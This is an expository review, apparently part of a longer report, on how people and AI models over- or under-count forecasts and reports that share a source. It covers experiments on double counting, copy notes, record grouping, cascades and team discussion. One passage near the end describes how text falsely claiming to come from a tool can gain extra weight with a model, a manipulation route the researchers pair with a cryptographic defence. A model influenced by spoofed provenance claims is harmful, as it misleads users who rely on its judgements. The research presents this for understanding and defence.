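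People who had read four articles with four different experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve. Those who had read four articles with the same expert were 13 points more confident than the third group. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants could generally pick the experts' names out of a list afterward, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every name correctly.

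These readers may have had a good reason not to discount the repeated expert, because an economist whom four journalists independently chose to quote may be especially well regarded. A second experiment therefore used essays about a Swedish tax, written by students who could not have checked the claims. All the favourable essays contained the same six facts, so reading more than one provided no new information. Four essays still raised confidence by 12 points when they cited different sources and by 11 points when they cited the same one.

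Many readers made this error even though they said they would find separate sources more believable. In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose articles with separate sources, a third found both kinds equally believable, and 16% chose articles with a single source. Among those who preferred separate sources, four articles with four experts raised confidence by 20 points, and four articles with one expert raised it by 14. The 6-point difference wasn't significant, but this group was small, so they may still have modestly discounted the articles that shared an expert.

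People did discount repetition in the last experiment, where the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Four articles that cited four different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four that cited the same witness raised it by only 4. Readers apparently understood that four reports of one sighting were still only one sighting. They seem to find this harder to see when articles repeat an expert's opinion, perhaps because each writer might have added some judgment.

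These experiments measured confidence but not accuracy, because the economy was invented and nobody could check it. Each extra article could have added something, so the experiments don't show that readers should have ignored them completely. But in the tax experiment the essays added nothing, and people still became more confident.

### Which ways of showing the overlap help

In Yousif and colleagues' experiments, naming the shared source was not enough to make people discount it. In one experiment, an instruction in bold type told participants to pay attention to the sources, and they had to identify them before rating their confidence. The result was 14 points for separate sources and 11 for a single one, again not a significant difference. When the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the answers, they found a partial discount, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same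 result. Making people look at the sources may therefore help a little.

Enke and Zimmermann tried several changes to their task, with much larger effects.

| Version of the task with overlapping reports | Median neglect (0 = none, 1 = complete) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 |
| Three times the reward for accuracy | 0.65 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |
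| Simpler set of reports | 0.00 |
| Alternating between overlapping and independent reports | 0.02 |

More money didn't help, and people made the same error in later rounds as in earlier ones. The hint in the third row contained no new information, but asked participants to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what that implied for their reports. Most people could do the arithmetic once they had noticed the problem. The medians make these changes look more effective than they were, though, because some people still counted computer A's estimate several times. Average neglect fell from 0.62 to about 0.25 with the hint and to 0.33 with the advice in the fourth row.

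These results suggest giving the manager one note about the whole group rather than a separate note on each forecast. Four notes that each name the AI model would resemble the articles that name the same expert. In a single note, the manager could be told that four of the six forecasts started from the same AI answer and asked to consider how much each colleague added to it. This would be closer to the hint that worked, but nobody appears to have tested such a note on probability forecasts. It would also be harder to follow than the hint, because the computer task has an exact solution, while the manager usually doesn't know how much each colleague relied on the AI.

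### Advice from several AIs

A person can also create the overlap by asking several AI models the same question and treating their agreement as confirmation. Tsuchiya and Baba studied this with 260 people, who each made 50 yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were simple statistical models, and a language model turned the reasons for their predictions into sentences. Participants were correct about 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

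Three AIs helped more than one on income, where accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, and on dating, where the medians were 64% and 68%. On reoffending, the third subject, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were no better than three on any subject. If AIs were independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five 84%. The AIs in the experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their majority vote was probably less accurate than that.

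People were much more likely to switch to the AIs' answer when the AIs agreed with each other. On the income task, people switched 84% of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them, but only 44% of the time when the AIs were divided two to one. This helped when the AIs were right, but it also led people to give up correct answers. People who had started with the correct answer kept it in 60% of cases against a divided panel and in only 21% against a unanimous one.

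People who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of three AIs usually adopted its answer, but they gave the right answer only 57% of the time. If the AIs had been independent, the panel would have been right in about 88% of these cases, and following it would have been sensible. The AIs' agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared. The same cases presumably misled them, and the participants had no way to see this.

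Disagreement had the opposite effect. People became more accurate after seeing five AIs split four to one, but not after seeing them split three to two. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) explains mathematically why users of large panels should expect some disagreement. With 20 independent AIs that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two AIs will disagree with the rest in 61% of cases. A user who takes any such split as a sign of failure would reject a lot of good advice.

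A narrow split should still reduce confidence. If 14 independent AIs are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of those where the vote is eight to six. Six votes on each side cancel out, which leaves the same evidence as two independent AIs that agree. Sasahara and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and they leave the question of how people respond to splits in large panels to future experiments.

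Agreement between two answers from the same model can mislead people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a display that split an AI's advice into separate recommendations for different types of input. Both recommendations came from the same model, and their agreement gave participants no information about whether the AI was right. But participants followed the advice more when the two agreed, and the more detailed display did not help them detect the AI's errors. The paper also cites an experiment in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as confirmation, even after the researchers had told them to count only independent support.

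The way people choose between their own answer and an AI's can be as costly as the overlap. Berger and colleagues express the accuracy of a person with AI advice as

p_H p_A + p_H (1 − p_A)(1 − F) + (1 − p_H) p_A H.

Here p_H and p_A are the accuracy of the person and the AI. H is how often the person accepts correct advice after a wrong initial answer, and F is how often the person accepts wrong advice after a correct one. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with one AI, H was 0.59 and F was 0.51, so people were only slightly more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice. With p_H at 0.64 and p_A at 0.70, the formula gives 69% accuracy, close to the observed 70.6%.

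Berger and colleagues instead propose that the person and the AI answer separately, and that a second person decides when they disagree. If the second person is also right 64% of the time and everyone's errors are independent, this would raise accuracy to 73%. Nobody has to judge when the AI is right, but the method needs a second person who hasn't seen either answer.

### What people infer when there is no label

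When some forecasters disclose their sources, readers may draw conclusions about those who don't. Suppose half of a firm's forecasts are made with AI, and 60% of those are labelled as such. Then 20% of all forecasts are made with AI but unlabelled, and 50% are made without AI, so an unlabelled forecast has a 29% chance of having been made with AI. A reader who assumes that four unlabelled forecasts are all human work would be wrong 74% of the time. In 32% of cases, two or more of the four would have been made with AI and might share a source that the reader doesn't suspect.

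Experiments on news headlines suggest that people draw conclusions from a missing label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues reported that warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines less. But people who saw these warnings also rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings at all. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

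In 2024, Altay and Gilardi tested labels that described where a headline came from, unlike those warnings, which were about whether it was true. American and British readers found headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers tended to assume that an AI had written the whole article without human help. The label "AI-assisted" on a forecast could cause a similar misunderstanding, because it could mean either that a colleague copied the AI's 80% forecast or that they only used the AI to find employment figures.

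Both experiments measured what people believed about single headlines. A manager with several forecasts has to decide how much each one adds to the others, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for forecasts. The inference from a missing label seems more likely to carry over, because readers only need to know that some forecasters use labels. A firm could reduce the ambiguity of a missing label by asking all six colleagues to state whether they had used an AI. Their answers would still be declared provenance, so a colleague who had used one could answer "no" to seem independent.

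## What AI models do with information about sources

The manager could also give the six rate-cut forecasts to an AI model, explain that four of them started from the same source, and ask for a single probability. To use this information well, the model must recognise that the four forecasts overlap and adjust its answer by the right amount. Some models correctly identify a shared source but still count it twice, while others discount it so heavily that they lose the evidence it contained.

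### Recognising a shared source but counting it twice

One clinical trial often leads to several papers, so medicine is a natural place to look for double counting. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims such as "erenumab reduces migraine frequency". For this claim, the model first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers also used two further papers, a later analysis of STRIVE's patients and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. In one task, the model saw both of these papers and had to pick the one from an independent study. In another task, in a separate conversation, it saw only one of them and had to assess the combined evidence, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

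OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the evidence, it wrongly marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with two other medical claims. GPT-5.5 correctly handled all 45 control cases, in which the new item was an exact repeat or there was no new item.

Instructing GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence trial by trial largely solved the problem. On two further claims, it had credited the same trial twice in four of five attempts. With the instruction, it never did, and it still credited the independent trials every time. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still credited the same trial twice in all five attempts on both claims. The results cover only five medical claims, and repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, not how common the error is. The outcome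 was also a yes-or-no mark, which doesn't show how much the second STRIVE paper raised the model's confidence. A later analysis of the same patients can justify a small increase in confidence.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in a larger test of 13 models. In some cases, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which answer it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed. In other cases, they varied whether the reports came from separate original records or from a shared one.

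| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after swapping the records | Change in choices with separate instead of shared origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

All four models could almost always identify which source had the better track record, but this had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. Shared origins seem to have no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices in this table, but in a simpler comparison, where two speakers passed on either one record or two, separate origins changed its choices by 42.3 points. Perhaps the sources' track records had already determined its choice in the more complicated cases. A single test of whether a model "understands"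 shared sources could therefore be misleading.

The models Zhang and colleagues tested had to choose between two answers, and the researchers treated neither as correct. If nothing else separates the answers, even a slightly better record is reason enough to choose the same side every time. GPT-6 Sol's 100-point change is therefore not an overreaction, but it doesn't show that the model would estimate a probability accurately.

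The researchers got some models to use facts they had previously ignored. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging those facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers tried. A manager who uses a model to combine forecasts should probably state the overlap next to the question and explain how to allow for it, as in the hint that helped Enke and Zimmermann's human participants.

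### Telling a model that several reports are copies

In the medical test, GPT-5.5 had to infer that two papers described the same trial. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, made the overlap explicit. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each claim came with one or more reports from invented news outlets. In some cases, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. In others, they added a table listing the same original story for each outlet, without an instruction on how to count the reports.

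| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three copies with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The figures are the shares of false claims that each model accepted as true. If a copy adds nothing, a model told about the copying should accept about as many claims as it does with one report. The note hardly changed the results for Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly. It accepted no claims with the note, compared with 64% when it saw a single report without one. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. The researchers conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources.

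A receiver like Gemini 2.5 Pro that learns four colleagues asked the same AI might ignore all four, even though their forecasts together deserve at least as much weight as a single forecast from that AI. Disclosure would then replace the error of counting one source four times with the error of not counting it at all. Which error is worse depends on how good the AI is. However, the models in this test are well behind the best of late 2026, and they had to answer "true" or "false". When they could also answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for every claim with the note, which is more reasonable than calling them all false.

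Notes worked less well when the reports were worded differently. Three differently worded reports persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, but only 36% of the time with a note that they were rewrites of one story. Even with the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash was persuaded 97% of the time and phi4 99%. Four colleagues who each explain the same AI forecast in their own words also produce differently worded reports from one source.

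Another option is to remove the copies before they reach the model, so that it doesn't have to interpret information about sources. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated stream of news, where each false claim appeared once and then in ten copies. Giving the model only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

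How well copy removal works depends on the software that finds the copies. The researchers' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that an AI had reworded. A second program, which checks whether a report contains names and figures missing from an earlier one, detected 91% of rewrites by the AI model phi4. It detected only 17% of pairs in which human journalists had relied on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. An AI forecaster that searches the news will often encounter copies. In a sample of 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet.

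### Dividing the same words into more records

Even without any copying, the way software formats evidence can change how much a source counts. Systems that search for documents usually pass them to a language model as a list of records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Across four small models and two collections of questions, using four records made the answer that the document supported 10 to 33 percentage points more probable, relative to the opposite answer. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

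Some of this effect came from formatting, because four records also contain more headers and labels. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. All 16 still went in the same direction, and 12 were clearly above zero.

The direction of the effect was less predictable when the researchers wrote four different kinds of text from one advertising brief about an invented product. Splitting the text into four records made three models favour the product more, by 10 to 27 points, but made Mistral-7B favour it 4 points less. The order of the material could matter more than its origin. For Qwen3-8B, giving four independent sources separate records raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order.

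Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records by source before the model sees them. Software would then delete exact copies within each group, keep whatever the remaining records add, and limit how much any group can contribute. The software needs information about which records belong together, not just the number of sources. Suppose four records contain different facts, and the first two share one source while the last two share another. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth would also give two groups, but would combine the wrong facts. They prove that software cannot always recover the right groups from the text alone if identical text can have different origins, so in practice somebody has to supply the provenance.

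### How large the discount should be

Software that limits each source's influence must also determine how much weight to give a second report from the same source. Shao and colleagues tested whether AI models can do this correctly, using the model of partly dependent reports described earlier. Two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports, each report is right 65% of the time, and every case has an exact answer. The starting probability of "yes" was 25%, 50% or 75%, and the correlation between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

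The prompt gave the AI models everything they needed to calculate the answer, including the error rates, the correlation and which reports came from which source. Suppose the starting probability is 50% and all six reports are "yes". Let a be the chance that a source's view is right, and e the chance that a report misstates that view. If the truth is "yes", the chance of three "yes" reports from one source is

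a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³,

because either the source is right and all three reports repeat its view, or it is wrong and all three misstate it. If the truth is "no", the chance is

(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³.

At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so these chances are 0.387 and 0.135. Each source multiplies the odds of "yes" by 2.87. Together, the two sources raise the odds from 1 to about 8.2, a probability of 89%. The same calculation gives 98% when the correlation is 0, and 78% when it is 1, which in effect means each source has reported only once.

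Four commercial models answered 2,976 such cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in all but two cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Both models followed it perfectly, and their forecasts got worse. When the reports were independent, the instruction raised the models' expected Brier scores by 0.044, about a third of the lowest achievable score of 0.133. When the correlation was 1, the instruction did no harm because the later reports added nothing.

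The instruction worsened the performance of the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 in some cases and improved it in others. The table shows how far the model's expected Brier score exceeded the lowest achievable score.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct probability after six "yes" reports | Haiku's excess without the instruction | Haiku's excess with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
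| 0 | 98% | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Without instructions on how to count sources, Haiku gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. At a correlation of 1, it gave three identical reports about as much weight as 2.9 independent ones. Telling it to count each source once improved its score by 0.030 in that case, but worsened it by 0.030 when the reports were independent, because Haiku then discarded good evidence.

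OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the four, often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction improved its score by 0.014 when reports were independent, even though Luna rarely followed it. Luna gave the answer that the rule implied in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the answer was the starting probability. Checking whether a model follows an instruction about sources is therefore a poor way to tell whether the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on questions whose outcomes are known, then comparing the Brier scores. On ordinary forecasting questions, this comparison would require many outcomes.

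A milder, safer note told the models that copies and rewordings add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It never worsened a model's score by more than 0.0002, but at a correlation of 1 it improved Haiku's by only 0.003. Listing the reports under a heading for each source improved the four models' average score by less than 0.002 at every correlation.

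Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol also distinguished new evidence from repetition. In another test, the researchers replaced one report with a new report from the same source, an exact copy of an existing report, or a paraphrase of one. Both models updated by almost exactly the right amount after a new report, and treated copies and paraphrases alike. Haiku updated 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as it should have after a new report.

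The strongest models can evidently do the calculation when they have the exact correlation and error rates. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol each matched the full-information answer to within a tenth of a point in all 998 cases. Real forecasters seldom know those figures. When Shao and colleagues repeated the cases without them and described the dependence in words, as one of four levels, Opus matched the answer equally closely in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435.

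The models no longer had the information needed to calculate that answer, so missing it was not necessarily a mistake. A tolerance of a tenth of a point also makes small differences look like failures. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, when the correct figure was 1.70. After six "yes" reports, that difference would change the answer from 89% to 91%. The researchers also ran this test later than the main one and, for Opus and Haiku, through a different service, so withholding the numbers may not explain the whole change.

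A manager who knows only that four colleagues asked the same AI could tell a model even less than the researchers did in that test.

### Claims about who supplied an answer

A message can also influence a model by claiming to come from a particular kind of source. Kawada and Kellis describe a model's response to a proposed answer with the formula

final odds = (initial odds)^w × evidence factor.

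The odds compare the proposed answer with some alternative. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w = 1 and multiply its initial odds by a factor that reflects the source's reliability. In nine models that solved arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their initial view too little weight once somebody proposed an answer. For example, if a model initially favours its own answer by 9 to 1 and w = 0.4, those odds fall to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the message's own influence is counted.

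The evidence factor depends partly on how a message's source is described. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave extra weight to an answer from a tool, and also to a user's message that merely reported what a calculator had said. In the second case, the extra weight comes entirely from wording that anyone can type. The researchers prove that if a model infers a message's origin only from text that an outsider can write, the outsider can get whatever extra weight the claimed origin brings. A cryptographic tag that software checks outside the conversation would prevent this by authenticating the declared provenance.

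Not every claim about a source has this effect. In tests by Metales and colleagues, a false note that three copies were independent reports did not significantly increase acceptance by any model. Attributing reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC didn't increase it either, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more doubtful when all three agencies supposedly published identical text. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether claims about a tool are generally more persuasive than claims about independence.

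The formula also predicts that a second, equally strong message proposing the same answer will move the model's log-odds only w times as far as the first. With w = 0.4, two agreeing messages have 1.4 times the effect of one. The correct figure is 2 if they are independent and 1 if the second is a copy. Kawada and Kellis's experiments confirmed that the combined effect of agreeing messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In their formula, this discount arises because the model underweights its earlier view, and it is the same for copies and independent messages. A model might therefore seem to correct for shared sources without taking any account of them.

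Asking the model to check a source first may not help. As described earlier under self-explanations, models adopted at least 93% of the wrong logic solutions they had rejected when asked to check them. Kawada and Kellis found that a model's verdict on a proposed answer had the most effect on whether it used that answer when the check was easy. For example, multiplying the last digits of two numbers is enough to reject many wrong products. Checking whether two forecasts are independent is much harder, so a model might call a claim of independence doubtful and still give the forecasts full weight. Nobody has tested this on forecasts, but GPT-5.5 treated the medical trials in a similar way.

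The same source can also help one model and harm another. Let G be a model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting a source improves the model's accuracy only if the source is right more often than

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋),

provided that correct suggestions help more than wrong ones. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time alone, 98% after a correct suggestion and 60% after a wrong one. It needs a source that is right more than 79% of the time. A weaker model whose figures are 40%, 90% and 20% needs one that is right only 29% of the time. A source that is right 60% of the time would raise the weaker model's accuracy to 62% and lower the stronger one's to 83%. Kawada and Kellis observed this pattern in their experiments. Disclosing a source's true reliability would help the stronger model only if it then stopped following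 so many wrong suggestions.

### Training models to follow the evidence

Developers can also train a model to handle shared sources correctly instead of giving it instructions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, this way in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They used artificial sets of reports about a yes-or-no question. Each report was labeled as either a new observation or a repeat of a specific earlier report. The examples also included how often each source had been right before.

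These facts determine the correct probability. Suppose the question starts at 50% and a source that was right in seven of eight earlier cases reports "yes". If all levels of reliability seemed equally likely before those eight cases, the chance that the source is right this time, and so the correct probability of "yes", is (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 80%. More reports relaying the same observation don't change it. By the same formula, a second, independent source that was right in five of eight cases has a 60% chance of being right. If it also reports "yes", the odds are multiplied by 1.5, from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%. They should rise by the same factor even if the first observation had already been relayed eight times.

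Ordinary training would show the model many such cases with their correct probabilities. Huang and colleagues added penalties that compared the model's answers across related cases. One penalised the model for changing its answer when a report only relayed old evidence. Another penalised it when new evidence that followed a series of relays moved its answer by the wrong amount. A third penalised it for changing its answer when the same reports appeared in a different order.

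After eight relays, Qwen3-4B's log-odds had drifted by an average of 1.01 with ordinary training and 0.09 with the penalties, a 91% reduction. For Phi-4-mini, the reduction was 89%. If the drift was upward, a forecast that should have stayed at 80% would have risen to about 92% with Qwen's ordinary training but only to 81% with the penalties. Errors in the response to new evidence also fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi.

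A model could achieve low drift by ignoring every later report, so Huang and colleagues compared cases in which the same author gave the same answer, either as a relay or as a new observation. With ordinary training, Qwen's answers differed between the two cases by only 3% of the correct amount, and Phi's by 7%. Training with the penalties raised these figures to 78% and 77%. The models had therefore learned to treat the two kinds of report differently, though the difference was still too small.

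The improvement carried over to a simulated conversation in which people repeated the model's answer back to it. In each of three rounds, the model's answer came back to it as one new report, and simulated people relayed it one to three more times. They relayed confident answers more often, which could make the model even more confident. The penalties reduced drift and the other measured errors by 65% to 77% for Qwen and by 79% to 91% for Phi.

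These reductions are relative to ordinary training on the same sets of reports, not to the models before training. The penalised models also learned from 13 versions of each set, while the others learned from seven, so some of the improvement may come from the extra material. Both models are small, and the test compared how strongly they favoured "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of asking them to state a probability.

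The method also assumes that the record of each report's source is complete and true. Huang and colleagues treat finding out the source as a separate problem. A model trained this way should discount the four rate-cut forecasts if someone tells it that they relay one AI answer. If the colleagues who gave the forecasts declare them as four new observations, the model will presumably give each one full weight, as it was trained to.

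## Teams that exchange forecasts, reasons and sources

If the six colleagues discuss the rate cut before they answer, the one who studied the employment figures can tell the rest something they didn't know, and all their forecasts may improve. But a colleague with a well-founded forecast of 45%, based on conversations with business owners, may also abandon it after hearing four people say 80%, and not mention those conversations. The team then loses evidence that the manager would have had if the colleagues had answered without a discussion.

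### How a team can lose what its members know

In an *information cascade*, people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so later choices reveal nothing new. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites 1992 papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and colleagues for the theory.

Suppose a cut has a 50% chance beforehand, and each of the six has separate private evidence that is right 70% of the time. They answer "cut" or "no cut" in turn, and each hears the earlier answers. Anyone who finds the two outcomes equally likely goes with their own evidence.

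The first two colleagues both answer "cut", so the others can infer that both have evidence for a cut. The odds of a cut are now 0.49 to 0.09, or 5.44 to 1. If the third colleague's evidence points the other way, the odds fall to 2.33 to 1. That still makes a cut 70% likely, so the third colleague also answers "cut". The third colleague would give this answer with either kind of evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from it and faces the same choice. The fourth and all later colleagues therefore answer "cut" too.

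A manager who treats the six answers as independent puts the chance of a cut at 99.4%. But the answers contain only two pieces of evidence, which justify 84.5%. If the last four colleagues all had evidence against a cut, the team's full evidence would justify only 15.5%.

Adding people to the sequence barely helps. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were, so a cascade starts as soon as a pair agrees. A pair agrees on the right answer 49% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time, so the chance of a wrong cascade in a long sequence is 0.09 / 0.58, or 15.5%. A majority vote of 19 people who answered independently would be wrong only 3.3% of the time.

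Stating percentages could prevent the cascade. After two "cut" answers, the third colleague would forecast 70% with evidence against a cut and 92.7% with evidence for one, so the others could tell which evidence the third colleague had. But this works only if they know how good everyone's evidence is and that none of it overlaps. If the first two had asked the same AI model, their answers would count as one piece of evidence, and a third colleague with contrary evidence should say 50% instead of 70%. Disclosing the source would reveal this overlap, which the percentages alone wouldn't show.

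### People who see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied groups that exchanged estimates without reasons. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

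When people saw one another's estimates, the estimates converged and people became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up towards the edge of the group's estimates, where an outsider who saw the cluster would be less likely to look.

The average that some participants saw may have been a poor guide, because a few people guessed far too high. Across all groups, the average first estimate of the number of murders was 838, while the true number was 198. The geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence, was 174, and a summary like this might have helped participants more.

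In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) suspected that people also needed to hear reasons. They had groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each of 16 questions for 90 seconds in an online chat, with everyone's initial estimates and confidence on the screen. After the discussion, the students' estimates were significantly more accurate than their initial ones on 12 of the questions. People who worked alone did not improve significantly on any.

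The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because these scores measure individuals' errors and Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's. Individuals' errors can shrink just because their estimates converge, even if the group's average doesn't change. For example, suppose two people estimate 60 and 100 when the truth is 90. If they both move to 80, their average squared error falls from 500 to 100, but the group's average is still 80.

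A 1974 study by Best, which Gürçay and colleagues cite, tested the effect of reasons more directly. Groups that received both estimates and reasons were more accurate than groups that received only estimates.

### When discussion helps

In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams, who estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate, but the results were mixed. Discussion was more likely to help when the members who knew most were also the most confident beforehand. The researchers attribute this to groups usually listening to their most confident members.

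The researchers didn't assign teams to be well or badly calibrated, so something else about the better teams could explain part of this pattern. If the explanation is right, AI could disrupt the process, because a colleague who has just read a fluent answer from a model may sound surer than one who spent a week talking to business owners. Disclosing the source would at least let the team ask whether the first colleague's confidence comes from their own knowledge.

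Other studies also suggest that the effect of exchange depends on the group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped depended on how initial estimates were distributed and on how much a few people dominated. *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* (Stafford) describes an experiment in which groups of five at a live event discussed questions for one minute each. Averaging the answers of four groups gave better estimates than averaging those of 1,400 individuals.

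Forecasters who worked in teams also did better in the Good Judgment Project, even though teammates tended to be wrong together. In a 2021 analysis by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, as summarised by the blog Entropic Thoughts, teams had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the baseline group. Reduced noise, meaning random variation in the forecasts, accounted for about 0.03 of the improvement, and better information for only about 0.01. Pooling facts may therefore have contributed little to the teams' advantage.

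### Teams whose members hold different facts

Psychologists use a task called a *hidden profile* to study whether teams pool facts. In this task, the facts that everybody knows favor the wrong answer. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 81 teams of students, who had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each participant saw only three good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most people would therefore prefer a wrong candidate at first, and the team would discover the mistake only by combining its members' facts.

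Some teams consisted of three people. Others had three people and a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that had access to all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, the chatbot replaced the third person and had access only to that person's share.

| Team | Facts known to only one member that the team mentioned | Teams that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | 28.0% |
| Two people and a partly informed chatbot | 58% | 28.6% |
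| Three people and a fully informed chatbot | 79% | 67.9% |

For the fully informed chatbot, the middle column refers to facts that only one of the people knew. Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time.

The partly informed chatbot recommended a wrong candidate because the facts it had favored that candidate. Teams accepted its advice only 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed chatbot. They were right to doubt its recommendation, but they still needed its facts. They discussed those facts intensively, yet chose no better than teams without AI. All eight teams that chose correctly had a member who had preferred the best candidate from the start. Sharing evidence evidently isn't enough if the team doesn't then reconsider its conclusion.

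Zercher and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much. A team that knew its chatbot had seen only part of the file might have used the chatbot's facts and ignored its recommendation, but the experiment didn't test this. The teams also used an old model and chose between candidates rather than making a forecast.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent that supplied facts improved some forecasts. Teams of four or five baseball fans used a text chat to forecast 34 games, with four and a half minutes for each question. In a random half of the discussions, an agent followed the conversation, searched the web for missing facts and posted them with their sources. For example, when one team doubted a pitcher, the agent pointed out that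 he had done well in recent games.

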